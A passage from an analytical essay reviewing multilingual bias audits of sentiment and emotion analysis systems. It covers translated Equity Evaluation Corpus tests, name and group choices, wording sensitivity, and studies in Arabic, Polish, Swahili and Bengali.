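- The Spanish words for frightening situations are a copy of the words for sad people, which would produce sentences like "The conversation with her was depressed".

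These mistakes may appear only in the printed lists. If the corpus also has the columns reversed, some of the Spanish gender comparisons run in the opposite direction from the rest, and real differences could cancel out. The corpora are public, so anyone reusing them should check.

### How large the corpora are

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give these sizes for their test sets, with the English original for comparison:

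| Language | Gender | Race or migrant origin |
|---|---|---|
| German | 3,200 | 5,236 |
| Spanish | 4,240 | 6,360 |
| Japanese | 3,340 | 2,004 |
| Chinese | 4,928 | none |
| English | 2,880 | 5,760 |

The paper calls these numbers counterfactual pairs, but they probably count sentences. The two numbers in the English row add up to 8,640, the total number of sentences in the EEC, and there would be half as many pairs.

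The sizes differ because languages differ in how many grammatical variants and words for people they have. The Japanese tests have 20 × 167 and 12 × 167 sentences. If the gender test has 20 terms, as the English one does, the race test has only 12, or six pairs. The same six contrasts would recur in all 2,004 sentences, so an unusual score for one term would affect a sixth of the result. The English test has the same weakness, but it averages over more words.

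Câmara and colleagues kept closer to the original size, with 8,460 sentences in Spanish and 8,040 in Arabic. Both sets are smaller than the original because some English emotion words shared a translation. The Spanish list has one fewer situation word, and each situation word is used in three templates for each of 60 people, so 180 sentences are missing.

### Which groups to test

Gender terms translate fairly directly, but a list of African American names would be little help in a Japanese or German audit. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used published sources to decide who counted as a minority, to avoid relying on their own stereotypes.

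For German, they used a 2010 report by Githu Muigai, the United Nations special rapporteur on racism, on his visit to Germany, and a 2020 report by the country's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. They chose immigrant groups, such as Turks, that sources like these identify as targets of hate. For Japanese, they used an encyclopedia of contemporary Japanese culture and *Japan's Minorities*, edited by the historian Michael Weiner. Their second 2023 paper, *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, mentions Koreans and Okinawans among the categories for Japanese and Arabs among those for German.

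Documented discrimination is a good reason to suspect bias in text, but the word a test uses for a group may miss the people the sources describe. The Japanese test uses *kankokujin*, which means a South Korean national, while Japan's long-established Korean minority often goes by *zainichi*. A sentence about a *kankokujin* could also be about a tourist from Seoul. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that identity terms sometimes conflate race with country of origin, but consider them more precise than first names.

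The Chinese test covers only gender, because no comparable sources were found for race. Racial bias in Chinese sentiment analysis therefore remains an open question, although China officially recognises 55 ethnic minorities that a test could cover.

### "Him" against "the Turk"

After picking a minority, the researcher needs something to compare it with. Pairing "the conversation with the Turkish man" with "the conversation with the German man" doesn't work well because the second phrase is unnatural. Germans seldom call someone "the German man" when writing about life in Germany, just as Americans seldom write "the white man" unless race is the subject. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 inventory of pitfalls in bias benchmarks by Su Lin Blodgett, Gilsinia Lopez and colleagues, warns against such contrasts for this reason.

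Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues usually leave the privileged group unmarked. Their German example contrasts *dem Türken* ("the Turk") with *ihm* ("him"). They make exceptions for gender, where "man" is as natural as "woman", and for first names, which both groups have.

Although the unmarked form solves one problem, it makes the sentences differ in grammar as well as ethnicity, because *dem Türken* is an article and a noun while *ihm* is a pronoun. *Ihm* appears in all kinds of texts, but *Türken* is probably rare in the product reviews used to fine-tune the systems, and a system might react to any unusual noun. Calling a person "the Turk" is also blunter than saying "him", so part of a lower score may correctly reflect the tone, as with *gaijin* in Japanese.

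Adding a second nationality could show how much of the gap is specific to Turks. If a system scored sentences with *dem Türken* 0.30 lower than sentences with *ihm*, and sentences with *dem Schweden* ("the Swede") 0.25 lower, only 0.05 of the gap would be specific to Turks. The rest would come from naming a nationality at all. If sentences with *dem Schweden* scored the same as those with *ihm*, prejudice in the training text would be a much better explanation. Replacing *ihm* with *dem Mann* ("the man") would also remove the switch from pronoun to noun.

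The Japanese example has a similar flaw. The paper translates its two sentences as "The conversation with that person is annoying" and "The conversation with that Korean person is annoying". In Japanese, the first sentence uses *sono hito* ("that person"), but the second uses only *kankokujin* ("Korean person"), without *sono*. Japanese nouns do not show whether they are singular or plural, so the second sentence can also mean that talking with Koreans was annoying. That is ruder than complaining about one person, so a lower score might be fair. Putting *sono* in both sentences would fix this.

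Despite these flaws, the race tests still have some value. A large drop in score for a minority term is a problem for anyone whose reviews contain the term, whatever the cause. But the gap does not measure racial prejudice alone.

### Names that change meaning across borders

The Spanish tests use first names, which avoid the mismatch between noun and pronoun. But no one has established how reliably names represent a group, a drawback also listed in the 2021 inventory. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues add that a name carries information about gender, class, place of birth and generation as well as race, so changing the name changes several of these at once.

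Their Spanish test contrasts names associated with migrants with names that are not. The names come from an earlier paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others, which drew on a Chilean survey, Salamanca and Pereira's *Prestigio y estigmatización de 60 nombres propios en 40 sujetos* (2013). Salamanca and Pereira chose 60 names, 20 that they expected to carry a stigma, 20 prestigious and 20 neutral. They asked 40 first-year speech therapy students at the University of Concepción, aged 18 to 22, which names would get them teased, which would make them popular, and which they associated with a low or high social level.

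The students largely agreed. All 19 men associated Byron with a low social level, and 19 of the 21 women said the same of Shirley. Agustina got 19 votes for a high social level. The survey asked about class and did not sort names into migrant and non-migrant. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concede that their list partly conflates migrant status with class, but consider this acceptable for their purposes. A gap between the two sets of names could therefore reflect bias against migrants, against poorer people, or both, and the test cannot distinguish between these.

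Another problem is that the students were Chilean but the translator came from Spain, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say that the Spanish of their test matches the dialect of their training reviews. A name associated with poverty in Concepción may have a different association in Madrid, or hardly any. A small gap might only mean that the system has not learned Chilean associations.

The Spanish corpus by Câmara and colleagues treats a different group, Latinos, as the minority. It compares "Latino" names with "Anglo" ones, both taken from the US Social Security Administration's records of popular baby names of the 1990s. Treating Latinos as the minority makes sense in the United States, but in most places where people write Spanish, José and María are ordinary names and Brittany is unusual.

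The Chilean survey suggests that the privileged and stigmatised groups would be reversed. All ten of its stigmatised male names are English, including Kevin, Justin and Michael. Michael is also on the list of Anglo names that Câmara and colleagues treat as privileged. Sofía is prestigious in the Chilean survey, while Sofia is on Câmara and colleagues' Latino list. A positive result on one Spanish test could therefore correspond to a negative result on the other.

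The Arabic test raises the same question, because it treats Arabs as the minority in text that mostly Arabs write. Its male names are also more recognisably Arab than its female names. Câmara and colleagues took the men's names from a psychological study of attitudes towards Arab Muslims. That study had no women's names, so they used the ten most popular names for baby girls on an Arabic parenting site. The men's list has Muhammad, Hassan and Umar, while the women's includes Mila, Lyn and Maria, which is also on the Latina list. Any weaker reaction to Arab women than to Arab men may come from this difference in the names.

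Asking local people would probably produce better lists of names. Câmara and colleagues invited their translators to suggest popular names for social groups in countries where their language is spoken, but this was optional, and the study's lists came from elsewhere.

### Would different wording give a different answer?

Even a faultless translation is only one way to word a sentence. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much wording matters in English. They wrote 40 new versions of the seven EEC templates that contain an emotion word, changing the tense, swapping in synonyms, adding an exclamation mark or reordering the sentence. For example, "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]" became "My interaction with [person] was [emotion word]". A small group of language-technology experts reviewed the versions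 and voted out unsuitable ones.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 1,200 of the 2018 contest's tweets and ran a paired t-test on each template to see whether the model scored sentences about men or women as more positive. With the original wording, sentences about men scored significantly higher in six templates, and the seventh showed no significant gap. Rewording the templates changed the result in 13 of 40 cases. For the conversation template, three of the six new versions still showed a gap in favour of men, and the other three showed none.

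The verdict is a crude measure, though, because a gap can cross the threshold for significance while hardly changing. Of the 13 changes, nine went from a gap favouring men to no significant gap, three went the other way, and only one reversed the direction of the gap. Of the 40 new versions, 28 favoured men, 11 had no significant gap and one favoured women. An auditor who used one of these wordings would be unlikely to conclude that this model favoured women, but could easily conclude that it had no gender bias.

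Some of the rewording also changed the meaning. One new version of "[Person] feels [emotion word]" describes the person as dealing with a situation that fits the emotion word, which is about events more than feelings. Part of the instability may therefore be a legitimate reaction to the difference in meaning.

Other kinds of bias test seem more fragile. Seshadri and colleagues also tested which traits a language model associates with men, using the template "[Person] is [trait]". The model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. The figure rose to 67% when "is" was changed to "was", and fell to 6% with "can be described as". *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which varied the construction of bias benchmarks on a wider set of models, reports consistent findings.

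These results matter more for multilingual work than for English, because every translation is also a rewording. For example, "found himself in" a situation in the English corpus becomes "was in" in the Chinese one. If a Chinese system had a larger gap than an English one, the difference could come from the systems, the languages or the phrasing. Seshadri and colleagues tested a single English model, so their study doesn't show how large the effect of phrasing is in Chinese or German. For the word-counting baselines in languages with many word forms, I expect it to be at least as large as in their study.

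### What makes a translated test more trustworthy

The most direct remedy is to write several versions of each template in every language, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend for future work. Suppose six German wordings of the conversation template gave gaps of 0.20, 0.05, 0.15, −0.02, 0.18 and 0.10. The average is 0.11, but a single wording could have given anything from −0.02 to 0.20. With that much variation, a gap of 0.08 in English would be no evidence that the German system was more biased. The drawback is that native speakers must write and check every version.

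Native speakers catch a different kind of error. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with one translator per language. The Japanese translator had professional experience, and the others had training in linguistics. The team generated sentences from the first draft of each corpus, reviewed 200 per language by hand, corrected the templates, words and rules, and repeated the process.

That should remove errors that affect a whole template, but it can miss rarer ones. Suppose one emotion word sounds wrong in one German template, spoiling 20 of the corpus's 8,436 sentences. A random sample of 200 would miss all 20 about 62% of the time, and two such samples would miss them about 38% of the time. Reviewing every combination of template and emotion word once, with a single person in the blank, would be more reliable and would mean reading only a few hundred sentences.

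Using natural sentences makes it harder to compare languages fairly. The closer a translation stays to the English, the more comparable the two tests are, but the odder its sentences may sound, and a system's reaction to odd sentences is weak evidence of how it treats real reviews. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues generally chose natural wording, so their corpora are better suited to comparing two systems in the same language, where both score identical sentences, than to ranking languages by how biased their systems are.

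## What have audits in other languages found?

Most of the evidence outside English comes from the two teams that rebuilt the Equity Evaluation Corpus. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested software that predicts star ratings in Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish, with English for comparison. Câmara and colleagues tested software that scores the intensity of emotions in Spanish, Arabic and English. Both teams found bias in every language they tested, but they disagree about whether gender or racial bias is more common. Smaller studies cover Arabic tweets, the names of Polish politicians and texts by Swahili speakers.

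### Star ratings in five languages

For each language, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained three kinds of system on Amazon reviews, with equal numbers of reviews from one star to five:

- a word-count classifier, which has no pre-training and gives each word its own weights;
- a BERT model pre-trained in that language and then fine-tuned on the reviews;
- a distilled BERT model, which is a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one. Companies often use these because they are cheaper to run.

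They trained each system five times and kept the label that most of the five versions chose. Spanish had no comparable distilled model.

The systems differ a lot in accuracy. The table gives their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. A system scores high if it finds most of the reviews with a given rating and rarely gives that rating to other reviews. With five equally common ratings, random guessing would score about 0.2.

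| Language | Word-count | Pre-trained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.61 | none |
| English | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues show the mean score gaps only in charts, but the word-count classifiers, which were the least accurate systems, had the largest gaps for both gender and race in every language. Pre-training made the gaps much smaller. The gender gaps often disadvantaged men, as they did in most of the English systems of 2018. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that which gender is disadvantaged depends on the task. Software that sorts biographies by occupation tends to favour men because it links them with prestigious jobs, but text also links men with violence and aggression, which lowers a sentiment score.

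The contingency tables show which mistakes produce the gaps. In the German word-count classifier's table for race, many pairs are in the bottom left corner, where the unmarked sentence scored 5 and the sentence about an immigrant scored 1. Each of these pairs adds 4 points to the total, so if one pair in ten did this and the others matched, the mean score gap would be 0.4, more than three times the 0.12 discussed earlier. The Japanese classifier often changed a neutral label to very negative, which adds 2 points per pair. The pre-trained German model more often changed neutral to negative, which adds 1. It also scored the unmarked sentence lower in some pairs, which reduces the gap.

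The way a word-count classifier works probably explains the jumps. It typically adds up the weights of all the words for each label and returns the label with the highest total. Suppose "Das Gespräch mit ihm war irritierend" has a total of 1.0 for very positive, 0.9 for very negative and less for the three labels in between. If *Türken* adds 0.2 to the very negative total, the label jumps from 5 to 1, because the method ignores the order of the labels. The word has the same weights in every sentence, so the same jump recurs throughout the test. In a pre-trained model, a word's effect depends on the words around it, which would produce smaller and more varied changes.

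English systems tended to be less biased than the others, although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used the same kinds of model, amount of data and type of text in each language. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because the test sentences differ between languages. The English classifiers were also the most accurate, and fewer mistakes mean fewer chances to mislabel one sentence of a pair.

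In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report that copies of the same system trained with different random starting values were about equally accurate on reviews but differed substantially in bias. Taking a majority vote among five runs smooths out these differences. A company that deploys a single model doesn't get this smoothing, so its system could be noticeably more or less biased than the published results for the same training method.

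### Emotion scores in Spanish and Arabic

Câmara and colleagues used the contest's 2018 tweets to train systems that score anger, fear, joy and sadness from 0 to 1. They compared five methods in each language: a BERT model for that language alone, the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, fastText word embeddings, and a word-count classifier. They froze the pre-trained models and trained a small network on top instead of fine-tuning them, partly because there were few labelled tweets and partly to measure the bias in the models as published.

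Mean score gaps cannot show whether a system treats Black women differently from what its treatment of Black people and of women would suggest. Câmara and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the scores for all the test sentences:

Score = β0 + β1 × minority + β2 × woman + β3 × (minority × woman)

"Minority" is 1 if the sentence refers to someone from the minority group and 0 otherwise, and "woman" is 1 if it refers to a woman and 0 otherwise. β1 is the difference between minority and majority men, β2 is the difference between majority women and majority men, and β3 is the additional difference for minority women beyond β1 + β2. A positive coefficient means a higher score for the emotion.

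For anger in English, with Black and white names, the coefficients were:

| Model | Black (β1) | Woman (β2) | Combination (β3) | Black women against white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.008 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.041 |
| mBERT | 0.014 | 0.018 | −0.015 | 0.017 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | −0.001 | 0.003 | −0.004 | −0.002 |

The last column is the sum of the other three. Câmara and colleagues tested for the stereotype of the angry Black woman and concluded that all three models showed the opposite, because β3 is negative in each. But β3 measures only what remains after the separate effects of race and gender. mBERT scored sentences about Black women as angrier than sentences about white men, and XLM-RoBERTa gave the two groups nearly the same scores. Only BERT clearly showed the opposite of the stereotype. Câmara and colleagues mention that the other coefficients may have absorbed some of the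 bias.

They also write that sentences about Latinas scored higher for joy across the pre-trained models in English and Spanish, but β3 is positive and significant in only three of the six cases and slightly negative in two of the Spanish ones.

All these numbers are small, and the differences in score may be even smaller. Câmara and colleagues used beta regression, a method for values between 0 and 1 that usually models the logarithm of the odds. If theirs did, a coefficient of 0.04 changes a score by at most 0.01.

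The English BERT model scored Arab names higher than Anglo names for anger (0.061), fear (0.037) and sadness (0.064). The Arabic BERT model scored them lower for anger (−0.026) and fear (−0.016), and higher only for sadness (0.034). We would expect this difference if the models learned these associations from their training text. Arabic text mentions people called Hassan in all kinds of contexts, while English text probably mentions them more often in news about war and terrorism. The same name can therefore carry a different bias in each language, so an English audit may not apply to the Arabic version of a product.

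### How much can a weak model show about bias?

Several of these systems predicted emotion intensity poorly. The table shows the range of correlations between predicted and actual intensity across the four emotions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT for that language | 0.56–0.60 | 0.39–0.56 | 0.36–0.54 |
| mBERT | 0.37–0.51 | 0.19–0.51 | 0.11–0.38 |
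| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.39–0.49 | 0.14–0.36 | 0.14–0.25 |
| fastText | 0.45–0.54 | 0.40–0.56 | 0.40–0.56 |
| Word-count | 0.50–0.54 | 0.40–0.64 | 0.37–0.48 |

The lowest correlation, 0.11, is for mBERT on fear in Arabic, which means the model's scores account for about 1% of the variation in the real ones. Nobody would use that system to measure fear, so we can learn little from its bias about systems in use. The fastText results for Spanish and Arabic are identical to three decimal places on all four emotions, so one set was almost certainly copied by mistake.

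Weak models can also look fairer than they are. XLM-RoBERTa's coefficients are mostly between −0.005 and 0.005, probably because the frozen model gave nearly the same score to every sentence, regardless of the person or emotion described. Yet many of these coefficients are statistically significant. The regression has no term for the emotion word, so the difference between "furious" and "glad" counts as noise. Models that respond less to emotion words produce less of this noise, so smaller gender and race gaps can reach significance.

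In English, a gender coefficient of 0.002 for anger was significant for XLM-RoBERTa in the test with Latino names, but a coefficient of the same size was not significant for the word-count classifier in the test with Black names. The paired test that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used avoids this problem because both sentences in a pair contain the same emotion word.

### Does Arabic grammar look like gender bias?

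The gender results for Arabic stand out. These are the β2 coefficients, where a negative number means that the women's sentences scored lower:

| Model | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic BERT | −0.010 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| mBERT | −0.008 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| fastText | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.028 | −0.036 |
| Word-count | −0.029 | −0.021 | −0.052 | −0.031 |

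Câmara and colleagues highlight as a consistent finding that all five models scored sentences about women as less angry. But the two simplest methods scored sentences about women lower on every emotion, including both joy and sadness, even though stereotypes of women as less joyful and less sad contradict each other. All eight of these gender coefficients are significant at the 5% level, while none of the 24 for the same two methods is significant in the three English tests.

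Grammar is the most likely reason for the difference. As with Spanish adjectives, a word-count classifier can learn different values for the masculine and feminine forms of an Arabic emotion word. If the feminine forms of words like "furious" were rarer in the training tweets, the classifier would have learned weaker values for them and scored every emotion lower for women. This would still harm women, because the classifier would understate their anger and distress. The remedy would be more Arabic text about women, or a method that links the two forms of a word. Removing stereotypes from the training data would not help much.

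### Is gender or race the bigger problem?

Câmara and colleagues conclude that gender bias was the most pervasive, followed by racial and ethnic bias, then by bias against combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, however, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that racial bias was more pervasive than gender bias and generally larger, across a set of models that included multilingual ones. Average race gaps in their study were never against the privileged group, while gender gaps were sometimes against women and sometimes against men.

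The conclusion of Câmara and colleagues depends on which tests one counts. They ran five tests with five models and four emotions each, so there are 20 coefficients of each kind per test. Their tables mark these numbers as significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one in 20:

| Test | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Black and white names | 8 | 10 | 6 |
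| English, Latino and Anglo names | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| English, Arab and Anglo names | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Spanish, Latino and Anglo names | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Arabic, Arab and Anglo names | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 48 | 33 | 28 |

Gender leads by 15 overall, almost entirely because of the Arabic test and the English test with Latino names. In Arabic, grammar probably inflates the gender count. The English Latino test uses names such as Daniel and Maria, which many Americans of other backgrounds also have, so the names may carry little ethnic signal. The only test both teams ran is the one with Black and white names, which both took from the original corpus. Race leads slightly on that test.

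The German and Japanese race tests by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues have the mismatch between pronoun and nationality noun described in the previous section, but their gender tests do not. This weakens their conclusion, because the mismatch could make race gaps larger than gender gaps even without prejudice.

An independent check, *Bias at a Second Glance* (2022), suggests that the German result is not only a matter of wording. It compares names in German language models, so no pronoun is involved. GermanBERT and the German version of GPT-2 associated native names with pleasant words more strongly than foreign names, with average effect sizes of 1.25 and 1.75 (by a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is large). These associations exist before any sentiment training, so a German system built on such a model starts out favoring native names. The effect sizes don't measure how large the gap would be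 in a finished system.

I think the type of output probably matters more than whether the pre-trained models were fine-tuned or frozen. Fine-tuning on 200,000 reviews could shift the results either way, because it can add associations from the reviews or weaken the ones from pre-training. The 2022 study froze its models, which ruled out both effects. A group that gets lower star ratings is clearly worse off, but a lower emotion score isn't clearly good or bad for a group. The frozen English models scored sentences about Black people lower for fear and sadness but usually lower for joy as well, which Câmara and colleagues interpret as playing down Black people's emotions in general. Most of the 2018 contest systems had scored African American names higher for fear and sadness.

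Racial bias has a consistent direction in systems that rate text as positive or negative, and in that respect the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for gender bias. Which bias is larger probably depends on the language, the groups, the words used to represent them and the kind of score.

### Arabic tweets with the names changed

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, started from real Arabic tweets rather than templates, which produce stiff sentences that people are unlikely to post. They collected 250 tweets that refer to Arab culture, removed the name, food, place or other item that made each one culturally specific, and filled each gap with 50 Arab and 50 Western alternatives, giving two sets of about 12,000 sentences each. Two native speakers had labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral with almost perfect agreement, so this test has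 correct answers, unlike the EEC.

Naous and colleagues studied 16 language models, including Arabic-only models, multilingual models and chatbots. They fine-tuned some of them on Arabic hotel reviews and gave the generative ones five examples in the prompt. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for Arab and Western items, but nearly all the models produced more false negatives for sentences with Arab items, meaning they missed positive feeling more often. There was no clear pattern for false positives.

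Odd wording is unlikely to explain this result. A tweet about Arab cooking sounds natural with an Arab dish in the gap and strange with a Western one, so awkwardness should have counted against the Western items. However, the published comparison pools people's names with clothes, drinks, cities and football clubs. A model that rates a sentence about a Cairo neighbourhood too negatively may not do the same for a sentence about a man called Hassan. The result is therefore better evidence of cultural bias than of bias against Arab people.

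It also complicates the result from the Arabic templates, where Arab names scored as less angry and less fearful than Anglo names. The two tests measure different things, but I trust the tweets more because they are real text with known answers and because several of the frozen models in the template study barely worked.

### Politicians' names in Polish

A Polish audit shows how a model can learn from its training data to rate some names more positively than others. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested a model from their own laboratory that rates text from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). Given only the names of 24 politicians, the model returned scores from 42.3 to 56.6. A fair model would have given every name the same score.

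Party affiliation explained much of the difference. In a regression on 22 of the names, members of the opposition Civic Coalition scored 5.8 points higher than members of the ruling United Right. Names affected scores more in neutral sentences (standard deviation 4.4) than in politically charged ones (1.3). The EEC's neutral templates showed a similar effect.

Plisiecki and colleagues then deleted every training text that mentioned one of these politicians and trained the model again. The gap between the two parties fell from 5.8 to 1.6 points, so those texts had caused much of the bias. Some bias remained, possibly because the training data still had tweets about the politicians' relatives, such as the late president Lech Kaczyński, whose twin brother Jarosław was one of the politicians.

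Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the people who labelled the tweets let their political views affect the labels. That may be true, but tweets about a governing party are also likely to be more hostile. When they added the average label of the tweets that mentioned each politician to the regression, the party gap hardly changed, which is surprising under either explanation.

The regression also put women 9.8 points above men of the same party, but only two of the politicians were women, so the gap could easily be specific to those two. For questions of race and gender, the audit is useful mainly because it suggests how a model could acquire bias. If a model can learn from a few hundred hostile tweets that one surname is worse than another, it can learn the same about surnames common among Ukrainians or Roma, and nobody seems to have tested that in Polish.

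### Swahili and the ethnic group of the writer

Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025), in *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, tested how models treat different groups of writers. They collected 2,170 written answers from people in Kenya who had also filled in a survey about their health attitudes, such as trust in doctors and anxiety about visiting one. The models had to predict the survey result from the written answer. This task only partly overlaps with sentiment analysis, because the survey measured health literacy as well as feelings such as trust and anxiety.

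Kenyan Swahili varies with the writer's first language and background, and people mix in English, Arabic loanwords and the urban slang Sheng. Oketch and colleagues tested for bias between ethnic groups by comparing the scores models gave to trusting people from one group and distrusting people from another. A good model scores the trusting person higher. The measure of bias is the difference between how often a distrusting person from the first group outscores a trusting person from the second, and how often the reverse happens. For example, if a model ranked a distrusting Kamba writer above a trusting writer from another group 45% of the time, and a distrusting writer from that group above a trusting Kamba writer 15% of the time, the difference would be 0.30.

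SwahBERT, a model pre-trained on Swahili, had a difference of about that value when it predicted trust. On health literacy, it ranked Kikuyu writers too low, with a difference of −0.24, while Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model, ranked them too high, by 0.14. The bias therefore depends on the model and the task, and SwahBERT was not fairer than the general model.

These differences are large, but all the models were weak. SwahBERT ranked a trusting writer above a distrusting one only 64% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Comparable English models reached 84.5% on an English version of the task. When a model is wrong this often, differences between groups can be partly due to chance, especially for groups with few writers in the sample.

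### Languages with only parts of an audit

No published study appears to have tested sentiment scores with counterfactual pairs in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish, Korean, Portuguese or the main African languages. Related work on some of these languages suggests what such a test might find or need.

Bias in sentiment analysis would probably differ between Indian languages. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) tests word embeddings in several of them for prejudices common in the country, such as negative associations with Muslims or lower castes. These prejudices were strong in Hindi but mostly not statistically significant in Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi, Telugu or the other languages compared. In Urdu, the gender stereotypes were reversed, with male words closer to stereotypically female adjectives. The results of a Hindi audit could therefore be badly wrong for Urdu, even if the same sentences were translated.

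Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024), in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, found that existing methods for collecting gender-biased sentences worked poorly in Hindi, so they asked rural and low-income women for examples. The women's ideas of what is biased varied widely. A sentiment test that expects two fixed sentences to get the same score can't account for these differences, but the women's examples could supply more realistic templates.

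Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", so audits cannot swap one for the other, as they most commonly do in English. They have to indicate gender through names or nouns such as "mother" and "father". Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm (2024), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models*, translated English tests for gender bias and wrote new ones, including tests of bias towards Kurdish people, the minority most relevant to Turkey. They tested what language models associate with each group, not sentiment scores, but their material could still form the core of a Turkish sentiment audit.

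*On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (2019) examines whether translation software turns gender-neutral Korean pronouns into "he" or "she". Its test sentences use 124 positive and 200 negative expressions from a Korean sentiment dictionary, which native speakers checked for prejudice. Anyone writing Korean test templates could reuse that list.

*Beyond Systematic Bias*, a Brazilian study, compares how men and women label training data, using 1,465 diary-style sentences in Portuguese that each group labelled separately. The two groups agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the women chose "neutral" more often and were less consistent with one another. A company that hired only men to label its data would therefore start with slightly different training data from one that hired only women. Only a separate test could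 show whether the finished systems scored sentences about men and women differently.

Training data for sentiment analysis in African languages has improved a good deal. *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023) describes labelled data for 14 of these languages, including about 22,000 texts in Hausa but only about 2,400 in Swahili, along with lists of positive and negative words. An auditor could train a Hausa system on this data, but would still have to write the test sentences and decide which groups to compare.

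## What do two audits of Bengali show?

More than 260 million people speak Bengali, most of them in Bangladesh and the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) audits 13 public sentiment analysis tools for Bengali. It cites a comparison in which English has about as many native speakers as Bengali but hundreds of times as many language resources. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025, revised 2026) is a larger audit by three of the same four researchers. In both audits, most systems scored a sentence differently depending on the gender, religion or nationality it signalled, but which group got the higher score often varied between systems.

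### Why religion and nationality instead of race

British rule deepened the divisions between Hindus and Muslims in Bengal. In 1947 the British partitioned the region by religion. The mostly Hindu west became part of India, and the east, where most people were Muslims or lower-caste Hindus, became part of Pakistan. Millions of people had to move. The east won independence as Bangladesh in 1971. Today about 70% of Bengalis are Muslim and 28% are Hindu, while 57% are Bangladeshi and 34% are Indian.

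These divisions affect how people write. When printing presses arrived in Bengal, rich upper-caste Hindus in the west made their own dialect, Ghoti, the standard for print. People came to associate the eastern dialect, Bangal, with peasants and refugees. Bengali Muslims also use more words from Persian and Arabic, while Bengali Hindus use more from Sanskrit.

Das and colleagues wanted to study bias within one ethnic and linguistic community, so a contrast like that between African American and European American names would have been of little use. They chose religion and nationality because colonial rule had made these the sharpest divisions among Bengalis. They added gender because colonial rule had also hardened gender roles, and because little research existed on gender bias in Bengali software. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues cover nine categories of bias, including race, region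 and caste, in *BanStereoSet*, a newer set of 1,194 Bengali sentences for testing language models.

Bengal also has no single privileged religious group. Muslims are the majority in Bangladesh and a minority in India. Anti-Muslim prejudice is common in Western countries, but online hate speech in Bangladesh targets Hindus. Das and colleagues therefore tested for bias against either Muslims or Hindus.

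### BIBED, a test set from real sentences

Both audits use the Bengali Identity Bias Evaluation Dataset (BIBED), which Das, Guha and Semaan (2023), in *Bengali Identity Bias Evaluation Dataset (BIBED)*, released with a paper on how they built it. It was the only Bengali test set of its kind when they ran the audits. Most of its sentences come from existing texts: Wikipedia, the Bangladeshi national encyclopedia Banglapedia, classic literature, Bangladeshi laws and the website of Human Rights Watch. The researchers swapped the word for one group with the word for the other, which gave them:

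- 25,396 pairs that name women or men;
- 11,724 pairs that name Hindus or Muslims;
- 13,528 pairs that name Bangladeshis or Indians.

The rest of BIBED implies identity without stating it. In 8,834 sentence pairs, a word typical of Bangladesh replaces one typical of West Bengal, or the reverse. For gender and religion, BIBED has sets of 1,200 unpaired sentences with common names and kinship terms. Bengali has no separate words for "he" and "she", and its verbs do not change with gender, so the sentences indicate gender through names and words like "sister".

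BIBED is far larger than the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and its sentences are more varied. But swapping a word in a real sentence can change more than the identity it mentions. One BIBED sentence describes *Nolok* as a 2019 Bangladeshi romantic comedy. Changing "Bangladeshi" to "Indian" makes the sentence false, though this should hardly affect its sentiment. It is less clear that a sentence about women who stay silent when mistreated should get exactly the same score when it is about men.

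The sentences also differ from the social media posts and reviews on which most of the tools were trained, and many are plain statements of fact. Such sentences contain little evidence for a system that must choose between positive and negative, so the identity word can have a large influence, as it did in the neutral English templates and in the Polish audit. The tools may therefore show larger differences between identities on BIBED than they would on angry or enthusiastic comments.

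### Thirteen public tools

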